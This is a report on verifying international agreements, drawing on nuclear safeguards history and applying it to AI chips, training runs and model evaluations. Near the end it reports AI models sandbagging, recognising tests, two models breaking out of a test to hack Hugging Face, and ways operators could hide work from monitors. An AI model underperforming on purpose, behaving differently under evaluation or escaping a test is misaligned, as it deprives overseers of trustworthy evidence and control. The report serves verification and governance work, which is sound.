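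In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied on the promise of peaceful use. The sale agreement didn't provide for IAEA inspections, and India called the explosion peaceful. The main exporting countries responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, to agree on common conditions of sale. In 1992 they agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to countries that accepted safeguards on everything nuclear they had. But suppliers' leverage depends on their willingness to lose sales, and in 2008, under American pressure, they made an exception for India.

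### Counting plutonium and uranium

Safeguards began as bookkeeping. A government declares how much nuclear material each plant holds and reports what enters and leaves. Inspectors compare these records with their own measurements and use seals and cameras to detect any movement between visits. If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms, receives 50 and ships out 40, it should have 110 at the end.

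The IAEA bases its goals on the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which a country might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture. Its deadline for detecting a diversion depends on how quickly the country could turn the material into a weapon.

| Material | Significant quantity | Goal for detecting diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
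| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Fresh uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

These are goals for planning inspections, and the agency relaxes some of the deadlines for countries where it has found no sign of undeclared activity.

Bookkeeping alone can't meet the goals at a large plant. Suppose a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, and its annual account has a standard error of 1%, or 80 kilograms. To keep false alarms down to 5%, inspectors would have to disregard any shortfall below about 132 kilograms. They would then have a 95% chance of noticing a diversion only if it came to at least 263 kilograms or so, which is 33 significant quantities. More frequent accounts reduce this figure, and cameras and seals can reveal diversions that the accounts don't show.

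### Iraq's second nuclear programme

Another weakness of bookkeeping is that inspectors can only check the material they know about. Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. IAEA inspectors visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and found the declared material in place. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors didn't visit.

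The programme came to light only after Iraq lost the 1991 war and had to accept much more intrusive inspections. An Iraqi engineer defected and described it. On 28 June inspectors caught up with trucks leaving a site near Fallujah and photographed their loads while Iraqi guards fired into the air. The trucks were carrying parts of calutrons, electromagnetic machines for separating uranium isotopes. The United States had used calutrons to make the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned them as inefficient, so suppliers were hardly watching for them.

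After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from its declared, safeguarded reactor fuel. It hoped to have enough for one bomb before the inspectors noticed, but the Gulf War interrupted the work.

Nuclear suppliers and the IAEA both tightened their rules. In 1992 the suppliers added a long list of dual-use equipment, such as precision machine tools, to their export controls because Iraq had bought so much of what it needed from foreign companies. The same year, the agency's board confirmed that inspectors could ask to visit undeclared sites, a power the agency had on paper but had never used this way. In 1993 its staff began working out what further powers they needed. Some changes, such as taking samples at declared plants, required no new agreement. The rest went into a Model Additional Protocol, which the board approved in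 May 1997.

Governments that accept the Additional Protocol have to declare much more than nuclear material:

- uranium mines
- research on enrichment, even if it uses no nuclear material
- factories that make centrifuge parts
- exports of specialised equipment
- every building on a nuclear site.

Inspectors can visit any place on such a site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there. They can also wipe surfaces with a cloth and analyse the dust, since a few particles may show that someone enriched uranium in a building years earlier. The agency may ask to take such samples elsewhere in the country, though the government can offer a nearby location if it can't give access to the one requested. Managed access protects commercial and military secrets.

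None of this gives inspectors the right to search wherever they want, and the protocol binds only governments that choose to join. More than 140 have joined, but Argentina, Brazil and Egypt still hadn't signed it in 2025.

### Accidents and cheating at the same agency

After Chernobyl, governments working through the IAEA adopted notification duties and peer review. After Iraq's hidden nuclear programme was discovered, largely the same governments gave IAEA inspectors more access. Fukushima led only to voluntary safety reviews. In the nuclear field at least, the discovery of cheating strengthened verification more than physical harm did.

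Iraq's programme exposed a gap in the inspections and Chernobyl didn't, which is the obvious explanation for the different outcomes, but the two cases also differed in other ways. The Cold War ended between the two events, and the IAEA already had a safeguards inspectorate to strengthen. The nuclear powers, which pressed hardest for the protocol, also knew that its requirements would apply mainly to other countries.

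Discovering cheating isn't enough by itself to bring about inspections, since the exposure of the Soviet biological weapons programme didn't lead to a treaty with inspectors. There was no inspectorate to strengthen, and no supplier could have cut off the United States or Russia for refusing one.

### North Korea: detection without enough leverage

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, at least partly because the Soviet Union had made membership a condition of selling it power reactors. The Soviet Union never delivered them, and North Korea put off its safeguards agreement until 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. IAEA inspectors took samples, which indicated that it had separated plutonium several times over about three years, so it might have had much more than it had declared.

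In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two sites it suspected of holding nuclear waste. North Korea refused and announced the next month that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA's accounting had revealed a problem within a year of the first inspections, but nobody could make North Korea open the sites.

The United States next tried offering something North Korea wanted. In October 1994, North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium plants under IAEA monitoring in exchange for 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and, eventually, two modern reactors. It didn't have to account for its past plutonium until just before the key parts of the first reactor arrived. The freeze held for eight years. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, and the oil shipments stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, left the treaty the following month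 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Outside suppliers had little to withhold from North Korea. It mined its own uranium, and its main reactor was a simple design that needed no enriched fuel. China could have caused serious hardship by cutting off oil and food, but it feared North Korea's collapse more than its nuclear programme.

### Iran: access gained and lost

Iran depended much more on foreign trade. In August 2002 an exile group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz, and inspectors later found that Iran had hidden nuclear work for 18 years. Iran applied the Additional Protocol voluntarily from late 2003 but stopped in 2006, when the IAEA's board referred the country to the Security Council.

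Sanctions then tightened for several years. In 2012 the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil and barred its insurers, who dominated the world market, from covering tankers that carried it. Iran's oil exports fell by about half. Pressure through the insurance market, which had earlier helped to make owners install ballast tanks, now helped to bring Iran into negotiations. A new Iranian president and an American concession on enrichment also contributed.

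Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran capped enrichment at 3.67% and its stock of enriched uranium at 300 kilograms. It resumed applying the Additional Protocol and let inspectors monitor its uranium mines and centrifuge workshops. A dispute over access to an undeclared site could last at most 24 days. No other country had accepted such extensive checks without first losing a war.

The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began exceeding them a year later and stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. A government under pressure accepts inspectors only if it expects some relief in return, and Iran had lost most of that relief while it was still complying.

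Even with reduced access, inspectors could follow the growth of the declared stock. The IAEA estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which contains more than 10 significant quantities. Israel attacked that day, one day after the agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in early July.

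Inspectors later returned to some undamaged plants but not to the bombed ones. Iran agreed in September on terms for wider inspections but abandoned them in November, after United Nations sanctions resumed. In late February 2026 the IAEA still couldn't say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February. Iranian officials had already accused the agency of helping the attackers in 2025. Whether or not the charge is fair, Iran now has the same reason to keep inspectors out that Iraq had in the 1990s, when it feared they would help its enemies choose targets.

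## Verifying how AI chips are used

Nuclear inspectors count uranium and plutonium because nobody can build a bomb without them. Most proposals for verifying AI agreements involve counting chips for a similar reason. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm onto a small disk, but training a leading AI model takes many thousands of specialised chips. Governments could promise to declare every training run above a certain size, or to ban such runs altogether, and inspectors could check the promise by accounting for the chips.

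Governments have accepted verification when outsiders could see violations from a distance, when inspectors could check compliance without learning unrelated secrets, and when someone had the leverage to insist on it. Each condition holds only partly for AI compute.

### How visible a large training run is

A 2023 US executive order temporarily required companies to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of that size would take one chip 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or 100,000 chips about 29 days.

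If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of the servers, networking and cooling, a site with 100,000 chips needs 140 megawatts, about as much as 115,000 American homes. The 1.4 kilowatts is an assumption that roughly fits Nvidia's H100 chip. Newer chips do more work with the same energy.

A site that size needs large power lines and cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph. But an owner can make the same computation harder to notice by running it more slowly or splitting it among smaller sites.

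| Chips | Time for 10^26 operations | Power at each site |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 at one site | 29 days | 140 megawatts |
| 10,000 at one site | 290 days | 14 megawatts |
| 1,000 at each of 10 sites | 290 days | 1.4 megawatts |

The last row assumes that splitting the work between sites wastes none of it. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the University of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, plan for a future in which such losses are minimal. They expect satellites and intelligence agencies to reveal the broad outline of a country's investment in chips and power, and to make it riskier to leave a site undeclared, but not to reveal what a rival's data centres are computing.

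Missile silos were easier to verify than data centres. A silo counted against the limit whatever its owner did with it, so a photograph was enough. A data centre, like a chemical plant, is legal, and only some of its uses would break an agreement. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that research into better training methods is even harder to detect from outside, because it needs relatively few chips.

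### What inspectors might learn

An inspector checking how a data centre used its chips might ask how many there are, how they are connected, how heavily they were used and what they ran. According to Daley, the answers could also reveal how quickly a country can bring more computing power into use, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work, and how a leading company organises its training. The model weights are the most valuable secret because anyone who copies the file has the finished product, whereas an inspector could not steal an SS-25 missile by looking at it.

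Even a data centre's location may be sensitive. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that adversaries may increasingly see data centres as a way to harm their rivals. But Baker argues that governments have accepted similar risks before. Nearly all have disclosed where their nuclear power plants are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they based their nuclear weapons.

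Compute is easier to verify than missiles or bacteria in one respect, because a computer can check secret data and release only the result. Nuclear laboratories have built devices that do this for warheads. They measure a warhead's radiation and show inspectors only whether it passed. Such devices are hard to trust because they could leak secrets to the inspectors or give the host a false pass, and nobody can fully examine an advanced chip without destroying it. Researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides in a nuclear treaty could trust. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) reports that they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

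Governments can also avoid putting AI data centres next to sensitive military equipment, as Harack and colleagues advise. With fewer secrets near the chips, it would be easier to admit inspectors later.

### Who controls the supply of chips

*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the UN's scientific advisers, notes that only a small number of companies have the computing power to train the largest models. Anyone who controls these companies' supply of chips has some of the leverage that ports and insurers had over tanker owners.

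The United States has used this leverage mainly to keep chips from its rivals. By 2025 it was restricting exports of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and four colleagues. Chinese companies could still rent American chips in data centres abroad. In November 2026 the United States issued a rule requiring foreign data centres that supply Chinese AI companies to get an American licence, the Indian newspaper Jagran (2026) reported.

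These controls show that the United States can make chips harder to get, but not that withholding them would make governments accept inspectors. Nuclear suppliers sold reactors to countries that agreed to safeguards, whereas a government that expects to be denied chips either way has no such incentive to agree. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that if sellers could check how buyers used their chips, the United States could replace some blanket bans with conditional sales, which would be closer to the nuclear model and earn American companies more.

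Buyers can also get around the controls. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says large-scale smuggling is undermining the controls and examines whether regulators could check where chips are. Chinese companies, including Huawei, design their own AI chips, and every new restriction gives them another reason to improve those chips. Meanwhile, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration in November 2026 on protecting AI supply chains. It sets up five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

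Chip supply therefore gives the United States and its partners more leverage over smaller countries than over China, and gives nobody much leverage over the United States. An agreement between the United States and China would probably have to be reciprocal, like the INF Treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by AI researchers, takes this approach. The two countries would each run their own verification effort, with full access to the information that a joint technical body collected. Any member could demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory.

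### From counting chips to checking their work

Most proposals combine the same basic checks. Owners would declare their chips, and inspectors would trace random samples from the factory to the scrapyard to make sure nobody was secretly collecting large numbers. New chips would be easier to track than old ones. By one estimate, Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre chips in 2023 alone, and inspectors would have to find many of the chips sold before the checks began.

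The next step is to visit the declared data centres. *Summary: Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements about AI Development* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, describes in-person visits as the low-tech way to track chips. Inspectors could check the number of chips against the declaration, look for hidden rooms and undeclared cables, and leave cameras behind.

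Power meters could then help show how much computing the chips were doing, since every operation takes energy. But the energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the voltage, all of which the operator controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much this matters on Nvidia's A100, an older chip. They calculated the largest amount of hidden work that a power record couldn't rule out, as a share of everything the machine could have done in the declared number format. In the worst case the share was 116%, which is possible because hidden work might use a faster format. With the most additional checks, including re-running the declared work, it fell to 5.9%.

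Even 5.9% of a large site's capacity is a lot of computation. If the chips in the 29-day example normally reach 40% of their top speed, the site could do at most 2.5 × 10^26 operations in that time, and 5.9% of that is about 1.5 × 10^25. At that rate, its owner could complete a secret run of 10^26 operations in about 200 days. The 1.5 × 10^25 figure is an upper limit and assumes that the A100 result also holds for newer chips. But Kimpson and colleagues also assumed that the meter was perfect and that the declared work really ran.

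With attestation, chips would sign a record of the code and data they had used. This offers the most detailed view of what a chip has done, and some current chips already have the basic features, but these may not be secure. Intel reported that people found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of this technology in 2024. If the features on existing AI chips turned out to be unsafe, replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

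Cankaya's design, from the same institute as the *Summary*, doesn't rely on the AI chips to report honestly. It puts devices called network taps on the cables into and out of a group of chips and uses hashes, short codes that a computer calculates from data. Changing the data changes the hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. The checks would run as follows:

1. The tap calculates hashes of all the traffic and sends them to both the operator and the verifier. The operator keeps the data.
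2. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random.
3. The operator feeds the matching data into a small group of isolated computers at its own site. The operator trusts one of them, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts a third.
4. Each computer confirms that the data match the hashes and re-runs the declared work to see whether it gets the same result.
5. Software checks whether the work was allowed, for example whether it used an approved model.
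6. The computers compare their verdicts and, if they agree, release a short result that both sides can read.

An operator that can't produce the data fails the check. If the re-run gives a different result, the parties investigate, because the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault. If the computers produce different verdicts, none leaves the site, and the parties also investigate.

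Checking a computation by re-running it works only if the same computation gives the same result each time. AI chips round numbers as they add them, so adding them in a different order can change the result slightly. An operator could blame rounding for a mismatch, or hide information in the small differences. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), also by Cankaya, argues that a verifier can reproduce the result exactly if the operator records details such as the hardware, the software and the number of requests the chips processed together.

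Two related proposals also involve monitoring the traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) places the device on the link between a data centre and the outside world. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (2026) examines how well permitted work can predict the data leaving the cluster. Better predictions leave less room to send out the results of hidden work.

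Cankaya's scheme is most fully worked out for chips that are answering users' requests. Training is harder to monitor because the chips exchange far more data with one another, so the taps would have to either handle very fast internal connections or surround the whole cluster. This is a considerable gap, since many proposed agreements are about training.

### What a random sample can show

Re-running everything would take about as much computing as the original work, so these schemes check a sample. If 1% of the records are false, checking 300 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record, because the chance that all 300 are true is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The total number of records hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than 300.

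Detecting smaller violations requires larger samples. If only 0.1% of the records are false, 300 checks have a 26% chance of finding one, and it takes about 3,000 checks to bring the chance back to 95%.

The calculation assumes that:

- the operator can't predict or influence which records the verifier will pick
- the operator can't change a record after the verifier has picked it
- checking a false record always exposes it
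- the records cover everything the chips did.

If a check exposed only half of the false records it examined, 300 checks would still find a false record 78% of the time, which is useful. Incomplete records are a more serious problem, because a secret data centre provides no records to sample. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* explicitly leaves undeclared chips to other methods.

Some cheating could also go undetected even if every sampled request follows the rules. Cankaya considers a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers about 17 billion requests a day. After 3,000 checks that find no violations, 0.1% of requests could still break the rules, which is 17 million a day. That might be tolerable under a limit on total computing but not under a ban on helping people make weapons.

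If a fault caused one in 10,000 checks to fail when no one was cheating, 300 checks a day would produce about 11 false alarms a year. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system for typical faults beforehand and agree on how to investigate them, because a government that treated every fault as cheating would soon wreck the agreement, while excusing every fault would encourage cheating.

### Three designs and their timetables

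Harack and colleagues, Baker's group and Cankaya all think governments could eventually check how large data centres use their chips, but they disagree about where to check and what to rely on.

| | Harack and colleagues, 2025 | *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025 | Cankaya, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main idea | Use security features on chips or new network hardware, and check the data in a neutral data centre | Build up to six separate layers of checks | Add network taps to existing data centres and check the data on site |
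| Timetable | Rules on data-centre computing not verifiable today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort | Staff-based checks soon; hardware checks after more research | Installation in weeks or months |
| Main difficulty | Building a data centre that every party trusts | Making hardware secure against a government | Turning a paper design into a working system |

The timetables conflict less than they seem to. Cankaya's "weeks or months" is how quickly the equipment must be installed, not a forecast of when its design will be ready. Harack and colleagues think that separate monitoring devices might take as little as several months of focused work, while new features inside chips would take several years to design and spread. Their five-year timetable covers a whole system, including the political arrangements.

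A more substantial disagreement is over where to run the checks. A neutral data centre would be easier for the verifier to trust, but the operator would have to send encrypted secrets there. Cankaya keeps the data at the operator's site, which means securing a small checking facility at every data centre, or at least many of them.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes the system that depends least on any single invention. It combines security features on chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer would have to cover both declared and undeclared computing, because a cheat will choose the weakest point. If inspectors catch 95% of violations at declared sites but find only 30% of hidden sites, a cheat will use a hidden site, and the system will be only about 30% effective.

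The verification layers that rely on staff could start first because they need little new technology. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google's paper on Gemini lists 1,254, any of whom might disclose what they know. A government could still use a small, loyal team to reduce the risk of leaks, and fewer people will know about a project as AI takes over more of the engineering.

### What people have built so far

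Several of the parts exist, but nobody has yet put them together and tested them against a determined government.

| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Commercial devices in stock exchanges and telephone networks | A version that rival governments could both accept |
| Filters that remove hidden messages from traffic | A university prototype | A version with fixed circuits that software can't alter |
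| Exact re-running | Software tested on a small model with four billion parameters | A fast version for the largest models |
| Power measurement | Tests on A100 chips | Tests at the scale of a data centre |
| Confidential evaluation | A British government pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined | Hardware that could resist a government's attacks |

*If You Can't Trust Then Verify*, a plain-language account of Cankaya's design, notes at Cankaya's request that the design is a proposal and that many pieces still need extensive work. The open questions include how to install the taps securely, how to power the isolated computers without leaking information, and how a tap could safely raise an alarm.

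Cryptography might eventually replace the isolated computers. A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator prove that a computation followed the rules without revealing the data. Cankaya reports that one A100 took 803 seconds to prove a single pass of a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, three chips could produce about 300 proofs a day, enough for the sample above. The largest models would take much longer, and the method doesn't yet reproduce the chips' rounding.

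Baker's study of nuclear inspection suggests that governments shouldn't wait for all this to be finished. In each area of nuclear arms control, the strongest system followed a weaker one. The IAEA inspected research reactors before it inspected all of a country's nuclear facilities, and the superpowers allowed inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones. A limited system for chips would give inspectors experience and establish their legal powers.

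Baker also found that the strongest nuclear verification systems had no known major failures and had detected the few known attempts at serious violations. This is encouraging, but undetected violations wouldn't appear in the record. The IAEA's original safeguards also looked successful until inspectors discovered Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program.

### Does better monitoring make agreement harder?

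Daley accepts that monitoring will improve but doubts that this will necessarily make an agreement easier to reach. The argument is about a limited deal in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, but could both keep developing AI.

A government that fears spying will restrict what inspectors can see, which leaves the inspectors less certain about compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the other country can then call the checks inadequate and demand more access. That demand makes the first government more afraid of spying, and the cycle repeats.

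AI could speed up this cycle, because software that finds forbidden training runs can also find secrets in harmless-looking data. A series of attestations might show how often a company runs experiments, and a record of broken chips might show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could store the data and analyse it years later with better software, so a cautious government also has to consider what future systems might find.

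The cycle is plausible but not inevitable, and the test ban talks went through something like it. In Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control, the problem is access that helps a rival in a conflict, and some improvements in verification reduce that access. The scanner at Votkinsk measured one stage of a missile and left the rest hidden. Cankaya's taps would similarly limit access to data by giving the verifier only hashes and a short verdict. But they wouldn't hide the number of chips or the power supply, which may be what a military planner wants to know.

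Daley proposes several ways to slow the cycle. One is "filterability", which means designing each check so that the parties can separate evidence of compliance from other information, and the inspected country can confirm what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of this other information in six small verification tasks. Daley says nobody has shown that filterability would work across a whole agreement against a hostile government.

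Another option is to test claims about evasion before opponents use them politically. Independent experts would agree in advance on which threats to consider, try to defeat the checks, and publish their conclusions without explaining how to cheat. Opponents would then find it harder to treat every imaginable trick as proof that verification can't work. This would only help if both governments trusted the experts.

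Daley also wants joint tests to begin before governments have fixed their positions, as the Group of Scientific Experts did for the nuclear test ban. That group took two decades, so joint tests for AI would need short cycles and might start with unofficial exercises. Some groundwork is under way. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) bring together American, Chinese and other researchers to examine what the two countries could verify.

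The last proposal is to catch forbidden training runs before they finish, because once a run is over, the owner may already have copied the weights. Daley wants chips to attest to their work during training, along with a quick way to challenge suspicious activity and penalties that increase in steps. The IAEA aims to detect a diversion of separated plutonium within a month, but the training run in the 29-day example would be over by then.

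### What a limit on computing would miss

A limit on computing is useful only while dangerous models take a lot of computing to train. Training methods keep improving, so the amount needed for a given ability falls. If it halved every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 1.25 × 10^25 in three years. Training it in the same 29 days would then require only 12,500 chips and 17.5 megawatts. Governments could lower the limit each year, but inspectors would then have to watch many more sites, most of them doing ordinary work.

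Giving a model more computing power when it runs can also make it more capable. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and Daley notes that this can add abilities without a new training run. A rule that covered only training would miss these gains. Cankaya's system would record use as well as training, but this would require monitoring a much larger share of what AI companies do.

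Dispersed chips are a problem even if the operators of every declared site are honest. A company could rent computing power in a country outside the agreement, so the United States and China couldn't make a limit work by themselves. Harack and colleagues add that the best consumer graphics chips are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. Exempting them would leave a gap, but including them could bring inspectors into the ordinary computer trade.

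*Verifying International Agreements on AI* concludes that no limit of this kind can last indefinitely. It proposes using verification to monitor the newest models, so that governments understand what those models can do and have time to prepare defences before others catch up. If governments needed longer, they could also restrict chip manufacturing, which the paper describes as costly.

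## Verifying what an AI model can do and how it behaves

The amount of computing that went into a model is only a rough guide to what it can do. A treaty could instead set rules for the models themselves, for example by banning the release of any model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Governments might then have to check four different claims, each requiring a different kind of access.

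| Claim | Evidence | Access needed | What the access could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | Tests designed to bring the ability out | Evaluators run the model, and sometimes retrain it or study its internal workings | The weights; test questions that may contain weapons knowledge |
| Its safeguards work | Attempts to get around them; records showing that they ran | Evaluators use the complete system; inspectors see logs from every site that runs it | Ways around the safeguards; users' conversations |
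| The model in use is the one evaluators tested | Matching codes calculated from both | Inspectors get signed reports from the computers that test and run the model | Where the model runs and how often its owner changes it |
| The developer reports incidents | Logs, interviews, victims' accounts | Investigators see internal records and question staff | Unrepaired security flaws; secret uses of the model |

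### What a failed attempt proves

A model that designs a working cyberattack in a test clearly has that ability, but one that fails may have it too, because the evaluators may have asked in the wrong way. As with sampled records, 300 failures in a row would still be consistent with a true success rate of about 1%. At that rate, someone who tried 1,000 times could expect about 10 successes. The 1% figure also applies only to the methods the evaluators used.

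In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) give several reasons why tests may miss an ability. Evaluators may lack time or access, or someone may later discover a better way to use the model. The developer may also make the model underperform on purpose, or the model may do so itself, which researchers call sandbagging. Scher and Thiergart estimated that a method for ruling out sandbagging was one to five years away, and warned that it might be impossible for sufficiently advanced systems. In March 2026 MIRI, the institute that published their study, wrote that AI capabilities were still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

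Intelligence agencies could look for signs that a rival is using a much better model than the one it offered for testing. A very capable model would probably have visible effects on an economy or an army. But Scher and Thiergart note that two important uses, AI research and hacking, may be hard to see from outside.

### Safeguards and incident reports

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many also run filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. To verify these safeguards, inspectors would have to know about every running copy of the model and confirm that the filters cover each one. They could re-run a sample of past requests through the filter and compare the results with the developer's records, but this check would miss a hidden copy, just as it would miss undeclared chips. Anyone who has the model's weights can also run it without the filters and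 retrain it to stop refusing.

Incident reporting has the same weakness as the Chernobyl notification convention, because the party responsible is the first to decide whether there is anything to report. Swedish instruments detected the fallout from Chernobyl, but an incident inside an AI company may leave no trace that outsiders could detect. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

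Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, says companies' voluntary reports are not enough and wants mandatory reporting and a power to investigate serious incidents. Investigators could interview staff and protect whistleblowers, who can disclose things that no one thought to test for.

A public database would be easier to start. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examined 24 tools that nuclear inspectors use and rated this one among the most feasible for AI. The IAEA's system collects news, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day, and analysts check whether each item is relevant. An AI version would not need any government's permission. It could reveal that a company had left a known incident out of its reports, but it would miss anything that never became public.

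### How a certified evaluation works

Developers don't want to hand over their weights, and evaluators don't want to reveal their questions, since a developer could train the model on the answers. A certified evaluation keeps both secret and produces evidence of which test ran on which model. It uses a secure enclave, a part of a computer that the hardware encrypts so that even the computer's owner can't read it.

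Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a procedure that works roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret number into each chip and publishes a certificate that lets outsiders recognise the chip's signature.
2. When the enclave starts, it calculates a hash of each layer of software before running it. The chip signs a report containing these hashes.
3. The developer and the evaluator each check the signature and compare the hashes with those of the software they agreed to use. The report must include a random number that the person checking has just supplied, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.
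4. If everything matches, the developer sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in the questions, both encrypted.
5. Both sides approve the code. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

If either side wants to hide part of its code from the other, software checks that the hidden part uses only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

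The team used this method to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, on a single Nvidia H100 chip. One set of questions came from a reserve that no model had seen, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. This was a large step forward from the earlier British pilot, which used GPT-2, a model from 2019, and five sample questions. The team says the encryption adds less than 5% to the computing, so the main bottleneck is now legal agreements and code review.

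The guarantee depends on the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer not working together against the user. In this trial, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and provided the service that signed and verified the enclave's report. The evaluators also couldn't inspect all the code, because removing Google's proprietary parts would have taken too much engineering work. They knowingly accepted these limits, but a Chinese evaluator would have less reason to, because Google, Intel and Nvidia, whose technology the enclave used, are American companies subject to American law.

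A government could also attack the chip itself. Scher and Thiergart say that Nvidia didn't design these features to withstand advanced physical attacks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that an attacker may be able to work out secrets from a chip's timing and power use. It also notes that the largest models need several AI chips working together, which current versions of the features don't support.

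### Checking that it is the same model

A good test result is of little use if the developer then releases a different model. In Scher and Thiergart's scheme, the enclave calculates a hash of the tested model's weights and the code that runs them, and the chip signs the hash. Inspectors later get a signed hash from a data centre running a model for users. If the two hashes match, the data centre ran the model that was tested. To connect that model to a declared training run, inspectors could repeat part of the training and compare the resulting weights with those in use. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought this technology was one to four years away.

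The hash has to cover more than the weights, because instructions and connected software also affect what a model does. A Microsoft service already does something similar. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the service publishes a policy naming the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and its standing instructions, and customers can verify that it follows the policy.

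But a hash can't distinguish a minor update from a major one, because changing even one of a trillion weights changes the hash completely. This matters because developers often modify a model between outside testing and release. Scher and Thiergart suggest a tamper-proof record of every change, which would let governments limit how much a developer may alter a model without another test. Choosing the limit would be difficult, since a short round of extra training can remove a model's refusals while barely changing its weights.

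Less technical checks could begin sooner. Inspectors could watch the developer carry out its tests, which Scher and Thiergart considered feasible within a year. They could also repeat some of the tests on the public version to see whether it behaves like the version they tested earlier. Both methods would be less reliable than a signed hash from secure hardware, but they don't depend on new chips.

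### Why models are harder to track than chips

Matching hashes show that one computer is running the approved model, but not what any other computer is running. Models are also harder to track than chips. A chip is in one place at a time, and making another takes an advanced factory, but a model with a trillion numbers, stored at one byte each, fits on a pocket-sized one-terabyte drive. Someone can copy it in hours and leave the original in place, so an inspector would notice nothing missing. Nor can an inspector distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one by looking at the hardware, because both run on the same chips.

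Scher and Thiergart think the most promising approach is to keep the weights in a few closely guarded data centres and monitor those. The security would have to withstand even the developer's own staff, and foreign governments would need a way to check it. Developers could instead encrypt the weights so that only certain chips can use them, if those chips are secure enough. A more speculative idea is to run a small but essential part of every computation at a monitored site, so that no copy elsewhere could work without it, though a cheat would then try to reconstruct the missing part.

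### Models that recognise a test

Evaluators can't assume that a model behaves in a test as it does in ordinary use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked which were which. Shown one record of each kind, a model would have picked out the test between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than their predecessors.

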